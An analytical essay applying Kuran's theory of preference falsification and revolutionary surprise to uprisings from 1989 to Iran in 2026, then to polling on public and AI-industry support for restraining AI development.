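On 17 December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor, set himself on fire after a humiliating encounter with the police. Protests spread, and on 14 January 2011 President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled after 23 years in power. President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt, who had ruled for almost 30 years, resigned on 11 February. Protests or armed revolts followed in Bahrain, Yemen, Libya and Syria.

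Specialists knew that Arab governments were in trouble. Middle East Forum's *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* describes the regimes as clearly unpopular, with serious economic and demographic problems. But many academics were trying to explain why the rulers had lasted so long, which seemed more interesting. Muammar Qaddafi had ruled Libya since 1969, and the Assad family had ruled Syria since 1970. Their decades in power were evidence that these governments were sturdy, so the specialists had some reason for their confidence.

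Shamaileh (2019), in *Never out of Now*, argued that Arabs knew about one another's grievances. Corruption and favouritism were widely known, and surveys had found strong support for democracy before 2011. But people did not know how many others would risk protesting. If this is right, the Arab uprisings fit the threshold model better than the idea of preference falsification, because private preferences were fairly well known and thresholds were not.

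Even someone who knew the thresholds might not have predicted the day Ben Ali fell. In *How Erroneous Beliefs Trigger Authoritarian Collapse*, Wolf used new evidence to argue that popular protest, grievances and the army's role do not fully explain his fall. Wolf attributes the regime's collapse to mistaken beliefs that spread in the confusion of the moment. As in Leipzig in 1989, a forecaster would have had to predict how a few people at the top would act, as well as how the crowd would.

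Explanations appeared quickly once the governments had fallen. Beissinger, Jamal and Mazur wrote in *Explaining Divergent Revolutionary Coalitions* that the upheavals "took the world by surprise" and set off a search for causes, which turned up many candidates. Some writers credited the growth of social media. Kuran had described this pattern of surprise followed by explanation, though we should also expect competent scholars to look for causes after an important event.

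### Kuran's forecast and his commentary

Kuran had come closer than most to predicting the uprisings. Shamaileh quotes a 1998 passage in which Kuran wrote that a shock might lead a few people to voice their grievances and start a cascade. If it toppled one Arab autocracy, hidden dissidents in other Arab states might follow, "fueling a domino effect" through much of the region. He was right about the mechanism and the spread, but he said only that this might happen and gave no date. The uprisings began more than twelve years later.

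Kuran returned to the subject in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* (2011), a newspaper commentary dated 2 February, nine days before Mubarak fell. According to the summary Project Syndicate published with it, the mechanisms that make mass protest unpredictable are not unique to the Arab world, and unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression stops people from expressing their preferences openly. This claim is plausible, but it is as hard to refute as his earlier prediction that revolutions would keep surprising the world.

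Kuran was more accurate about events already under way. In the version that The Japan Times reprinted on 12 February, he observed that incumbents were resisting everywhere and that the old order would not yield without a fight. Over the next few years, wars broke out in Syria, Libya and Yemen, and the Egyptian army took power again.

Kuran's theory also has difficulty explaining why the uprisings made people in some other countries more cautious. Shamaileh compared Arab Barometer surveys conducted in Sudan before and after the revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt, and found that criticism of the Sudanese government decreased. Shamaileh argues that the revolutions made Sudanese people think their fellow citizens were more likely to protest, but that they feared what would follow if protests broke out because they had just been through a long civil war.

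In Kuran's 1989 model, people are always more willing to join the opposition when they expect it to be larger. The survey responses from Sudan suggest that people who fear chaos more than they dislike the government can become less willing. Kuran would point out, though, that the respondents were talking to an interviewer, so they may have become more afraid of the government rather than more supportive of it. Either way, news of a successful revolution does not push every neighboring country in the same direction. A forecaster who raised the estimated risk for every Arab state in February 2011 would have been right on average and wrong about several of them. Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, did fall after mass protests, but not until 2019.

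### Slee's objection

Cascade theories became a popular way to explain the Arab uprisings, especially among people interested in the role of Facebook and Twitter. The technology writer Tom Slee thought this popularity undeserved. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, he argued that simulations of people influencing one another through networks neglect organisations and institutions because networks are easier to simulate than trust, shared identity or the meaning of a symbolic date. Nobody has shown that these things are unimportant, and it is unsurprising to find a network in the results of a model that assumed one.

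Tunisia illustrates his point. Its national trade union federation had branches throughout the country, and some of them called strikes in January 2011. A union can tell thousands of people to stop work on the same morning, which changes what each of them expects the others to do. Thresholds can represent the result, but they don't explain why one country has such a union and another does not. This matters for forecasting because organisations are easier to observe than private opinions.

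Slee also argued that nobody can diagnose preference falsification until after an uprising. Beforehand, citizens who pretend to be content look just like citizens who are content. If observers can tell them apart, people are not hiding much and the theory explains less. He noted that Kuran wrote a good deal about hidden dissent under communism but nothing about Nazi Germany or Fascist Italy, where no internal uprising succeeded. This leaves open whether Germans and Italians were hiding their opposition or believed in the regime.

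The objection is partly right, but Slee considers only discontent that everybody can see or that nobody can see, and there are cases in between. The unpublished Leipzig youth surveys showed that preference falsification can hide citizens' discontent from one another even when a pollster can detect it.

Cairo may have been another such case. In Slee's *Notes on Identity, Institutions, and Uprisings*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci recalls visiting Cairo just after Mubarak fell. Her hosts pointed in amazement at people arguing about politics on street corners and told her that nobody had discussed it openly before, except online. People had kept much of what they thought about politics out of ordinary conversation, but anyone who read Egyptian websites could have seen some of it.

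Third, Slee objected to the assumption that people are safer in a bigger crowd. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there, and a government that ignores fifty protesters may shoot at fifty thousand. Slee suggested that people may join large protests because those protests matter more. Kuran's model can account for this, since joining a growing opposition brings rewards as well as safety. But if crowds sometimes raise the danger, the size of a crowd is a poor guide to how many people will come the next day.

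### Predicting nonviolent uprisings

The Arab uprisings exposed a gap in the research, since most forecasting models concerned civil war. Chenoweth and Cunningham (2013) admitted in *Understanding nonviolent resistance* that their field had been unable to explain why major nonviolent uprisings begin.

*Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2015) tested four families of theory, which attribute uprisings to grievances, modernisation, the resources people have for organising, or political opportunities such as a weakening regime. Political opportunity predicted uprisings best, while grievances and resources helped somewhat. The researchers then combined the strongest predictors to forecast the uprisings of 2011 and 2012. The results were mixed, even though Ulfelder had experience from working on Goldstone's model. The researchers concluded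 that people's choices may matter more than the conditions they live in.

Newer machine-learning methods do better, but they still predict unarmed campaigns less accurately than armed conflicts. Accuracy is often measured as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with an uprising above a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best recent models trained on data from 1995 to 2008 score about 83 percent for unarmed campaigns and 98 percent for armed conflicts. The difference is partly because wars tend to last for years, and the scores include correct predictions that a conflict will continue.

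For 2011, one such model gave Egypt a 51 percent chance of an unarmed campaign, but gave Tunisia only 0.3 percent, Bahrain 0.2 percent, Jordan 0.1 percent and Syria practically zero. All five countries had such a campaign. These tests were also run on past events, by people who knew what had happened in 2011.

The weak results for nonviolent uprisings fit Kuran's theory. Rebels need weapons, money and territory, which outsiders can often observe, while a peaceful uprising depends mainly on how many people will turn up. But the results do not show that forecasts fail because people conceal their views. Forecasts would also be poor if people formed their thresholds for joining only at the last moment, as Charles Kurzman argued, or if researchers had left out something observable, such as the strength of trade unions. The forecasts for 2011 don't settle which explanation is right. Egypt had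 seen years of open strikes and protests. Tunisia was tightly controlled and had seen fewer, so the model's failure to forecast its protests fits Kuran's theory. But the model also missed the protests in Jordan, where the press was freer than in Tunisia.

### Human and AI forecasters

Human forecasters can use information that yearly statistics leave out, such as a rumour of a split in the army. The best known are the "superforecasters", volunteers who did unusually well in tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. According to slides by the consultancy Parus Analytics, they are about as accurate as the Political Instability Task Force's models and ICEWS, a US system that counts political events in news reports. Prediction markets and combinations of models brought only marginal improvements. The task force had accumulated 2,700 variables, but only a few turned out to be important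 predictors.

AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments too. But a good average score, from a person or an AI, is little evidence that the forecaster can anticipate uprisings. Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. If 1 percent of countries have an uprising each year, a forecaster who gives every country a 1 percent chance scores 0.0099. A forecaster who uses the model in the base-rate example, and gives flagged countries 3.9 percent and the others 0.25 percent, knows far more about where uprisings will happen but scores almost the same, 0.0097. To find out whether a forecaster can anticipate uprisings, we have to look at the forecasts for the countries that had them.

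### Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025

Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, won a fourth consecutive term in January 2024 in an election that the main opposition party boycotted. In July, students began protesting against a quota that reserved government jobs for the descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Security forces killed hundreds of people, the protesters demanded Hasina's resignation, and on 5 August she fled to India.

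Nepal's government fell even faster. In early September 2025 it blocked most major social media platforms. Young people already angry about corruption marched on parliament on 8 September, and police killed 19 protesters that day. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned on 9 September.

No dated public forecast that gave either collapse a high probability has become well known. The published tests of Goldstone's model and of Chenoweth and Ulfelder's end more than ten years before the collapses, so they do not cover either one. Systems that forecast armed conflict are designed to predict a different kind of event. By Goldstone and colleagues' definitions, Nepal's uprising would not count as instability, because far fewer than 1,000 people died and no radical or undemocratic regime took over. A model that had put Nepal on a list of 33 risky countries would deserve a little credit, but that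 would not amount to predicting the uprising of September 2025.

Bangladesh fits Kuran's theory reasonably well. Hasina's critics risked arrest or worse, and the crowds grew much larger once others had shown they would defy the police. Nepal fits less well because it had competitive elections and a lively press, and people complained openly about corrupt politicians. Concealed preferences therefore can't have been the main reason for the surprise there. The more likely reasons are that nobody knew how many people would march, how the police would react, or how the killings would affect everyone else's willingness to protest. In both countries, larger crowds followed the killings, which is hard to explain if people join mainly because protesting has become safer.

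### Has the period of surprise become shorter?

Better data would shorten the period of surprise if observers could recognise a coming collapse earlier than they used to. For that they need either a warning before the first mass protests or enough time afterwards to see where events are heading. The time available afterwards has often been short:

| Country | Protests began | Turning point | Days between |
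|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 25 September 1989 | Berlin Wall opened, 9 November | 45 |
| Tunisia | 17 December 2010 | Ben Ali fled, 14 January 2011 | 28 |
| Egypt | 25 January 2011 | Mubarak fell, 11 February | 17 |
| Bangladesh | 1 July 2024 | Hasina fled, 5 August | 35 |
| Nepal | 8 September 2025 | Oli resigned, 9 September | 1 |

Five well-known cases cannot establish a trend, and other uprisings have taken far longer. In Iran, more than a year passed between the first demonstrations and the fall of the monarchy. But annual statistics are of little use for predicting when a government will fall, because all five governments in the table fell before the next year's figures could have reflected the protests.

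Forecasts that people update daily, as traders do with market prices on Iran, could help once a crowd has formed. An observer in Dhaka had several weeks to notice that the protests were growing despite the killings. An observer in Cairo had the example of Tunisia. In Kathmandu, only one night passed between the first deaths and the prime minister's resignation.

The improvement since 1989 in forecasting unrest before crowds form has been in ranking countries by risk. Governments and aid agencies can now have a list that, at least in periods when the model works, includes most of the countries where serious instability will begin, along with many where it will not. This is useful, and nobody had anything so systematic when the Shah fell. But there is no good evidence that it has given anyone earlier notice of when a peaceful uprising will start.

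## Syria and Iran, 2011 to 2026: when a collapse is expected

Forecasters in 1989 and 2011 mostly erred by expecting governments that faced little open opposition to last. Observers of Syria and Iran have made the opposite mistake. They saw open discontent and expected a collapse within weeks, but the governments survived. Kuran wrote mainly about collapses that nobody expected, but his theory also applies to these cases, because he argued that discontent alone is not enough to bring down a government.

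### Assad's thirteen years

Protests against Syria's President Bashar al-Assad began in March 2011, a month after Mubarak fell, and security forces fired on the crowds. By the end of the year some of Assad's opponents had taken up arms, and many foreign officials thought he would fall. In December 2011 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, said the Assad family had only weeks left in power. The same month Frederic Hof, a US State Department official, told Congress the regime was the equivalent of a "dead man walking". In January 2012 the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said it was a question of time before Assad fell, but admitted it could take a long time. Assad's prime minister defected that August.

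Assad held on with help from Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from September 2015, the Russian air force. By May 2023 the Arab League had readmitted his government, and many diplomats treated him as the winner of the civil war. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Russia. When the offensive began, hardly anyone had expected it to topple him.

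Kuran's definition of revolution does not cover an armed offensive at the end of a long civil war, but Assad's fall partly resembled a cascade. Many army units abandoned their positions with little fighting, and a soldier who expects his comrades to run has good reason to run first. Nobody could see how few soldiers would fight for Assad until the rebels attacked. However, the thresholds that mattered were those of soldiers rather than citizens, and a rebel army started the collapse.

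Barak's forecast was off by thirteen years. Hof and Clapper gave no date and were eventually right, but their forecasts, like Collins's for the Soviet Union, were vague enough to come true by luck.

### What Iranians think of the Islamic Republic

Iran now has something like the surveys that Kuran hoped for in 1989. The Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a research foundation in the Netherlands, questions Iranians anonymously through Psiphon and similar tools, which millions of them use to get around internet censorship. *Iranians’ Political Preferences in 2024* (Maleki, 2025) reported how people said they would vote in a free referendum on keeping the Islamic Republic. *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) gave newer answers to a second question, on political orientation, whose options included the view that the regime must go before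 anything else can change.

| Survey | Would vote against the Islamic Republic | Would vote for it | Say the regime must go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 71% | 18% | – |
| December 2022 | 81% | 15% | 60% |
| February 2024 | 75% | 17% | 40% |
| June 2024 | 68% | 20% | 36% |
| September 2025 | – | – | 41% |
| June 2026 | – | – | 47% |

In June 2026 another 23 percent wanted a "structural transformation" away from the Islamic Republic, and only 13 percent chose the Islamic Republic as their preferred system. Its opponents disagreed about what should replace it, with 34 percent of respondents wanting a monarchy and 28 percent a republic.

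These figures may overstate the opposition. In the 2026 survey, 77 percent of the 31,450 respondents were men, and 68 percent had been to university, compared with 26 percent of the population GAMAAN wanted to describe. Maleki weighted the answers to correct for this. But weighting cannot correct for political views, and people who answer a foreign foundation's questions through a tool for evading censorship may dislike the government more than other Iranians of the same age and education. Before the 2024 presidential election, GAMAAN expected a turnout of 22 to 35 percent. The official figure was 40 percent, which the government may have inflated. Pollsters who used telephone or face-to-face interviews expected 51 percent, so GAMAAN came closer, but its estimate was too low, as it would be if its sample included too many opponents. Even if its referendum figures were 15 points too high,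 a majority would still have voted against the Islamic Republic in every survey.

The government has similar information. The Sing Tao Daily article *伊朗政治信任危機浮現，內部民調揭示僅個位數民眾信任官員* (2026) described two surveys by pollsters linked to the Iranian system, which found that trust in political officials had fallen to single digits and that more than half of respondents supported fundamental reform.

Iranians still hide some of their views. When interviewers for the World Values Survey visited people in 2020, 69 percent said religion was very important in their lives. In GAMAAN's anonymous survey of 2026, 22 percent did. The two surveys agreed on the importance of work, which is not a sensitive subject (78 percent in both). Fear of the interviewer probably explains part of the gap on religion, but the surveys were six years apart, and users of Psiphon may be less religious than other Iranians. Even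 with anonymity, a quarter of GAMAAN's respondents preferred not to say whether they had joined the protests of January 2026.

Researchers can overcorrect for people hiding their views out of fear. *Measuring Political Support Under Censorship* (2026) starts from GAMAAN data on opponents of the regime who named a political figure they supported. Of these, 59 percent chose Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah. The paper raises this to 77 percent to allow for preference falsification, growth in his support since the survey, and what people did during the protests. The adjusted figure depends heavily on assumptions about how much people hid in a survey designed to let them speak freely. In GAMAAN's 2026 survey, which also included regime supporters, 48 percent viewed Pahlavi favourably.

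### The uprising and the war

On 28 December 2025, protests began in Tehran's Grand Bazaar over the collapse of the currency, which had lost about three-quarters of its value against the dollar in a year. They spread to all 31 provinces and turned into demands for the end of the regime. They peaked on 8 and 9 January, when the government cut off the internet and security forces killed large numbers of people. Iranian officials put the dead at 3,117, according to ZNetwork. CTV News reported that by late January the US-based group HRANA had verified more than 6,200 deaths, mostly of protesters. Thurston observed in *Protests and Rumors of Regime Change in Iran* that the protests were fading by then.

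GAMAAN's figures would not have helped anyone predict when this uprising would come. Hostility to the regime was highest in December 2022, during the protests that followed Mahsa Amini's death in custody, which the government survived. In the last survey before the new uprising, in September 2025, 41 percent wanted the regime gone as a first step, about the same as in 2021.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. US President Donald Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was finished. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March. In *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*, Asadzade (2026) found no significant reports of demonstrations against the government in the weeks after the attack, and no credible reports of major defections.

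The first phase of the war lasted 39 days. The United States and Iran then signed an agreement, but JNS was still describing recurrent US strikes in late July. On 5 December, Azizi (2026) wrote in *Tehran Games* that Mojtaba Khamenei had not appeared in public since the attack that killed his father, but was consolidating power through hardliners such as Mohsen Rezaei, whom he had put in charge of the Supreme National Security Council in August. Azizi also wrote that Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed and the US navy was blockading Iranian ports.

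### What the forecasters said

On 8 January the historian Abbas Milani published *Iran is on the edge of revolution* (2026). Five days later the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he assumed the regime was in its "final days and weeks" (Reuters, 2026), and on 28 January he repeated that it could be a matter of weeks. In *Iran’s coming reckoning*, Namazi (2026) thought collapse was likely. The security forces had already cleared the streets by 30 January, when the Institute for the Study of War published an analysis titled *The Days of the Iranian Regime Are Numbered* (2026).

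Others were more careful. In RAND's *Protests in Iran*, published on 14 January 2026, Michelle Grisé judged it most plausible that the government would restore stability through violence and some economic concessions, which it did. Her colleague Heather Williams thought Khamenei's death a likelier catalyst for change than the protests. He was killed in a foreign air raid six weeks later and the system survived, but that is weak evidence of what would have followed a natural death. New Lines Magazine's *Iran Is Not on the Brink of Revolution* predicted a long decline instead, and noted that observers had been waiting for the next Iranian revolution for decades.

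Some of the boldest forecasts are hard to score. Doran (2026), in *The Ayatollah's Regime Is Crumbling*, wrote that there was "no scenario" in which the Islamic Republic would survive 2026 with its power intact. His three scenarios were collapse, a takeover by a strongman from the Revolutionary Guards, and muddling through in a weaker state, which together cover nearly everything that could have happened. In March, the bank J.P. Morgan gave a 65 percent chance to "regime collapse or irreversible degradation", according to Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?* (2026). That forecast is also hard to score, because a regime that has lost its leader and can barely export oil might count as irreversibly degraded even though it still governs.

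Prediction markets, where traders bet on stated outcomes by stated dates, avoid this vagueness. In mid-January traders on Polymarket gave Khamenei an 18 percent chance of losing office by the end of the month and a 45 percent chance by 30 June, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Active Betting on Iran Regime Change on Polymarket* (2026). Those who bet that he would lose office by 30 June won, but anyone who treated this as a bet on the regime would have been misled.

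Two prices from mid-March concern the regime itself. Polyguana's *Will the Iranian regime fall before 2027?* (2026) recorded a 38 percent chance for the remaining 290 days of the year, and Polyguana's *Will the Iranian regime fall by March 31?* (2026) a 3 percent chance for the next 15 days. If the risk had stayed at 3 percent in every 15-day period, the chance of a fall by the end of the year would have been

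1 − 0.97^(290/15) ≈ 0.45, or 45 percent.

This is not far above 38 percent, so the traders saw the risk as almost evenly spread over the year. They thought the regime might well fall but had little idea when, roughly as Kuran would expect. By 4 May the price for the whole year had halved to 19 percent. In August Orrery's *Will the Iranian regime fall by September 30?* showed 2 percent.

Events with a 38 percent probability usually do not happen, so the regime's survival so far does not show that the estimate was too high. It is much stronger evidence against Merz, who gave the regime almost no chance of surviving.

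### Kuran's cascade and the men with guns

Several writers used Kuran's ideas to interpret the uprising. The Free Press' *Why These Iranian Protests Are Different* (2026) argued that people in the streets had realised that the ayatollah "has no clothes". In the folk tale, everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody says so until a child does. Iranians, however, had already openly denounced their government in nationwide protests in 2017, 2019 and 2022. The January 2026 uprising may have shown them that more people were willing to take risks than before, but it can hardly have revealed that the government was unpopular.

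In January 2026 the analyst Shahir Shahidsaless cited Kuran and called 1979 a textbook case of collapsing preference falsification, but he argued that Iran today is different. People are now well informed and opponents of the system are a majority, he wrote, so the obstacle is the lack of a leader who can turn repeated protests into lasting organisation. However, in GAMAAN's survey, 55 percent of respondents who said they had protested in January named Pahlavi's call as one of their reasons. A leader in exile could evidently help to bring people out at the same time, but he could not protect them or persuade their opponents to change sides.

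Other analysts put coercion first. In *What's Keeping the Iranian Regime in Power—for Now* (Miller, Sadjadpour and Wright, 2026), Karim Sadjadpour attributed the regime's survival essentially to the absence of visible splits in the security forces. He said many of the Shah's officials had studied in the West and could start again there, whereas the present elite has nowhere to go and thinks in terms of "kill or be killed". Iran met nearly all of five conditions for revolution, including a fiscal crisis, divided elites and a broad opposition, but its security forces remained united, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted in NextDraft's *Regime Changing*.

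If 3 million people took part and 6,200 of them died, each ran an average risk of about 1 in 500, and the risk on the worst nights, in the worst places, must have been far higher. In Kuran's model, a growing crowd makes joining more attractive. The government reversed this by killing more people as the crowds grew, so people who heard about a huge demonstration also heard about a massacre. Namazi describes the strategy as killing enough people, fast enough, to terrorise the rest into submission.

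Kuran's theory can, however, explain part of what the coercion school takes for granted. Soldiers and policemen also have private preferences and thresholds. Robin Wright, the third participant in the discussion with Sadjadpour, pointed out that many young men join the Revolutionary Guards for shorter hours or a better CV and do not share their commanders' rigid ideology. She recalled seeing some of them shout "Death to the dictator" from a barracks roof in 2009. But a soldier who refuses an order on his own loses his job or worse. The absence of defections therefore reveals little about what soldiers privately think, just as the absence of protests reveals little about what citizens think. Nasri's *When Encouragement Turns to Abandonment* cites reports from March 2026 of serious friction between the regular army and the Guards over supplies. If the security forces do split, the analysts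 who now describe them as united may be surprised.

### Why nobody rose after the bombing

Asadzade offered three reasons why the war did not restart the uprising. First, the Islamic Republic depends on a dense network of institutions rather than on one man, and its militias and mosques took control of neighbourhoods at once. Second, bombing made people think about safety before politics. Third, talk of redrawing Iran's borders stirred nationalism, even among some critics of the government. He reported that women without headscarves, including one security forces had beaten at an earlier protest, joined rallies supporting the war effort.

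GAMAAN's survey, taken in late June, supports the second reason better than the third. About 60 percent of respondents said the weakening of the Islamic Republic during the war had pleased them, and only 24 percent said the killing of Khamenei had upset them. Eight percent said they had turned against foreign military intervention and 4 percent said they had come to support it, though people are bad at recalling their earlier opinions. The share who wanted the regime gone was higher than before the war. Nationalism may have been stronger in March, when the bombs were falling, but it does not seem to have changed many minds for long. More probably, people who hated the government stayed at home because they feared the bombs and the militias, and because the internet was down.

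Asadzade contrasted Iran's institutions with personal dictatorships such as Assad's. The contrast helps to explain how Iran replaced a dead leader in eight days. It is less useful for predicting how long a regime will last, since Assad stayed in power more than a decade longer than forecast.

### For or against Kuran?

GAMAAN's surveys measure people's private preferences but not their thresholds, meaning how much open opposition each person would need to see before joining it. Those thresholds depend partly on what people expect the government to do to them. If 70 percent of people want the regime gone, sincere open opposition might still settle anywhere from almost nothing to 70 percent.

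This supports Kuran against the forecasters of January 2026. Many of them inferred from deep discontent that collapse was near, which is the mistake he had found in Marxist and relative-deprivation theories of revolution. It also supports his doubts about predicting when revolutions will happen. Observers had evidence from several surveys, a rapidly falling currency and a month of open revolt, but still could not say whether the government would last until spring.

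But the Iranian case counts against concealment as the main reason for the uncertainty. Iranians' preferences came close to being "written on their foreheads", as Kuran had put it to Yascha Mounk, and the outcome was still hard to see. Nobody knew how many people would keep marching after a massacre, or whether the soldiers would keep shooting. Kuran could answer that the soldiers were now hiding their preferences, as the public once had. That is plausible, but no one has evidence of what most of the soldiers think, and they may simply have been loyal, or afraid of what a new government would do to them.

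Iran therefore fits the threshold model that Kuran shares with Granovetter better than it fits the part he added, on concealed discontent. But Iran is only one country, and years of protest there had already exposed much of the discontent. Concealment may still be the main obstacle to prediction in places such as Romania in 1989, where hardly anyone had protested before.

### Every outcome has its explanation

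Historians would have had no trouble explaining a different result in either country. Most of the facts they would have needed were already available:

| Outcome | Facts that would make it look inevitable |
|---|---|
| Assad falls in 2012 | Arab rulers were falling, his prime minister had defected, and his army relied on conscripts from the Sunni majority |
| Assad is still in power in 2025 | Russia and Iran had fought for him, he had retaken most large cities, and Arab governments had accepted him |
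| Assad falls in December 2024 (what happened) | His allies were busy with other wars, the economy was in ruins, and his soldiers were badly paid |
| The Islamic Republic falls in January 2026 | The currency had collapsed, Israel had humiliated the armed forces, the leader was 86, and most people wanted change |
| The Islamic Republic survives 2026 (so far) | The security forces were united and willing to kill, and the opposition had no organisation inside the country |

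The second and third rows describe the same government at almost the same time, as do the last two. Each list is accurate, and a reader who saw only one would wonder how anyone could have expected a different outcome.

Before the outcome in Iran was known, some writers were already making claims that usually come with hindsight. Brookings' *The new Iranian revolution has begun* (2026) said in January that the crisis "should come as no surprise to anyone who has followed Iran closely", and that the regime was moving steadily closer to collapse even if it survived the uprising. The same article said the protesters faced steep odds and the government had a decisive advantage in coercion. Kashani-Sabet (2026), in *Iran’s Protests*, warned that observers usually call an uprising a revolution only afterwards, but concluded that Iran's moment "unmistakably, is now".

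Readers will later find the articles that match the outcome and admire their foresight, whether those are the ones above, if the Islamic Republic falls in 2027, or the one in New Lines Magazine, if it lasts another twenty years.

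## Support for restraining AI since 2023: what is hidden

In Iran, surveys showed what people wanted from their government but not what would make them act. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they favour *restraining AI*, meaning slowing, pausing or limiting the development of advanced artificial intelligence by law, treaty or agreement. These polls similarly do not show what would make people act on that view. Could this support turn into policy as abruptly as hidden discontent can turn into revolution?

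Kuran's argument applies only if people hide what they want, become more willing to speak or act when others do, and outsiders cannot tell how many others each person needs to see go first. These conditions may hold for some groups and not others. An ordinary voter risks very little by telling a pollster that AI is frightening, but an engineer at an AI company may risk a job and valuable shares, and a legislator may risk donations or votes.

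### What the public tells pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that the public had given almost the same answer in February. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered human survival and what companies should do. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* gives results from the summer of 2025.

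| Pollster and date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew, February 2026 | Pace of AI development | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 25% less concerned or not at all |
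| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | What US AI companies should do (four options) | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |

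Wording affects these figures, but all five surveys compared in Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found more negative views than positive ones. When Pew let people say they were equally excited and concerned, 37 percent did, while 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited.

This opinion is not newly revealed, since people who want restraint have said so for as long as pollsters have asked. In a 2023 survey described in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49 percent said AI development was too fast, 30 percent thought the pace was fine and 19 percent were uncertain. Compared with Pew's 2026 survey, which offered similar options, the share saying "too fast" seems to have risen by about 14 points in three years, although the samples and wording differ. Another pollster found in 2023 that 72 percent wanted to slow AI down,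 not far below the 77 percent who told Quinnipiac in 2026 that companies should slow down or stop.

Some respondents may still adjust their answers to fit their party. President Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown, yet 54 percent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, so many of them were willing to depart from his position. Doing so may become harder as liberals and conservatives diverge. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives worried about this in 2023. The share has since risen to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44 percent. If fear of AI comes to be seen as a Democratic view, Republicans will have more reason to hide it.

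### Opinion without action

What people would do about AI is much less clear. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken just before the summer. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely and left AI off their list, so fewer than one in ten of those who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue.

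AI became more prominent in September, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter rules for AI. But voters with that preference may still vote for an opponent with better economic policies. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of voters in that November's midterm elections, found that about 4 in 10 considered the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, which left about 3 in 10 for all other issues.

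Voters have been readier to act on local data centres. In March 2026, 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of its effect on electricity costs, water and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found large majorities against local data centres among November's voters. Local opposition could slow AI, but people who object to a data centre's effects on their community may have no view on whether governments should limit the computing done there.

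The gap between fear and action may exist because most people care less about AI than their answers suggest. In that case, there is no hidden support that could start a cascade. Or they may care but see no point in acting alone. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, about the AP-NORC poll. He feared losing his job to self-driving trucks and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that a majority expected superhuman AI to be developed despite strong support for regulating it.

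People who feel this way might campaign or change their vote if they thought enough others would. To find out, pollsters would have to ask them how many others would need to take part before they did, or what they would do if a candidate made AI the centre of a campaign. The published polls measure opinions about AI, but not thresholds for political action. Charles Kurzman's doubt about Iran also applies here, because people who have never seen a mass movement over AI may not know what would make them join one.

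### Staff who keep quiet

The best evidence of concealment comes from inside the AI companies. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and its rival Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

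Those four told one another, and then the public, something they would not say under their own names. This is close to what Kuran described, although they hid their identities more than their opinions. The thirteen signatures cannot show how many colleagues agreed but stayed silent.

Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and gave up his shares in it. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. At least two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him.

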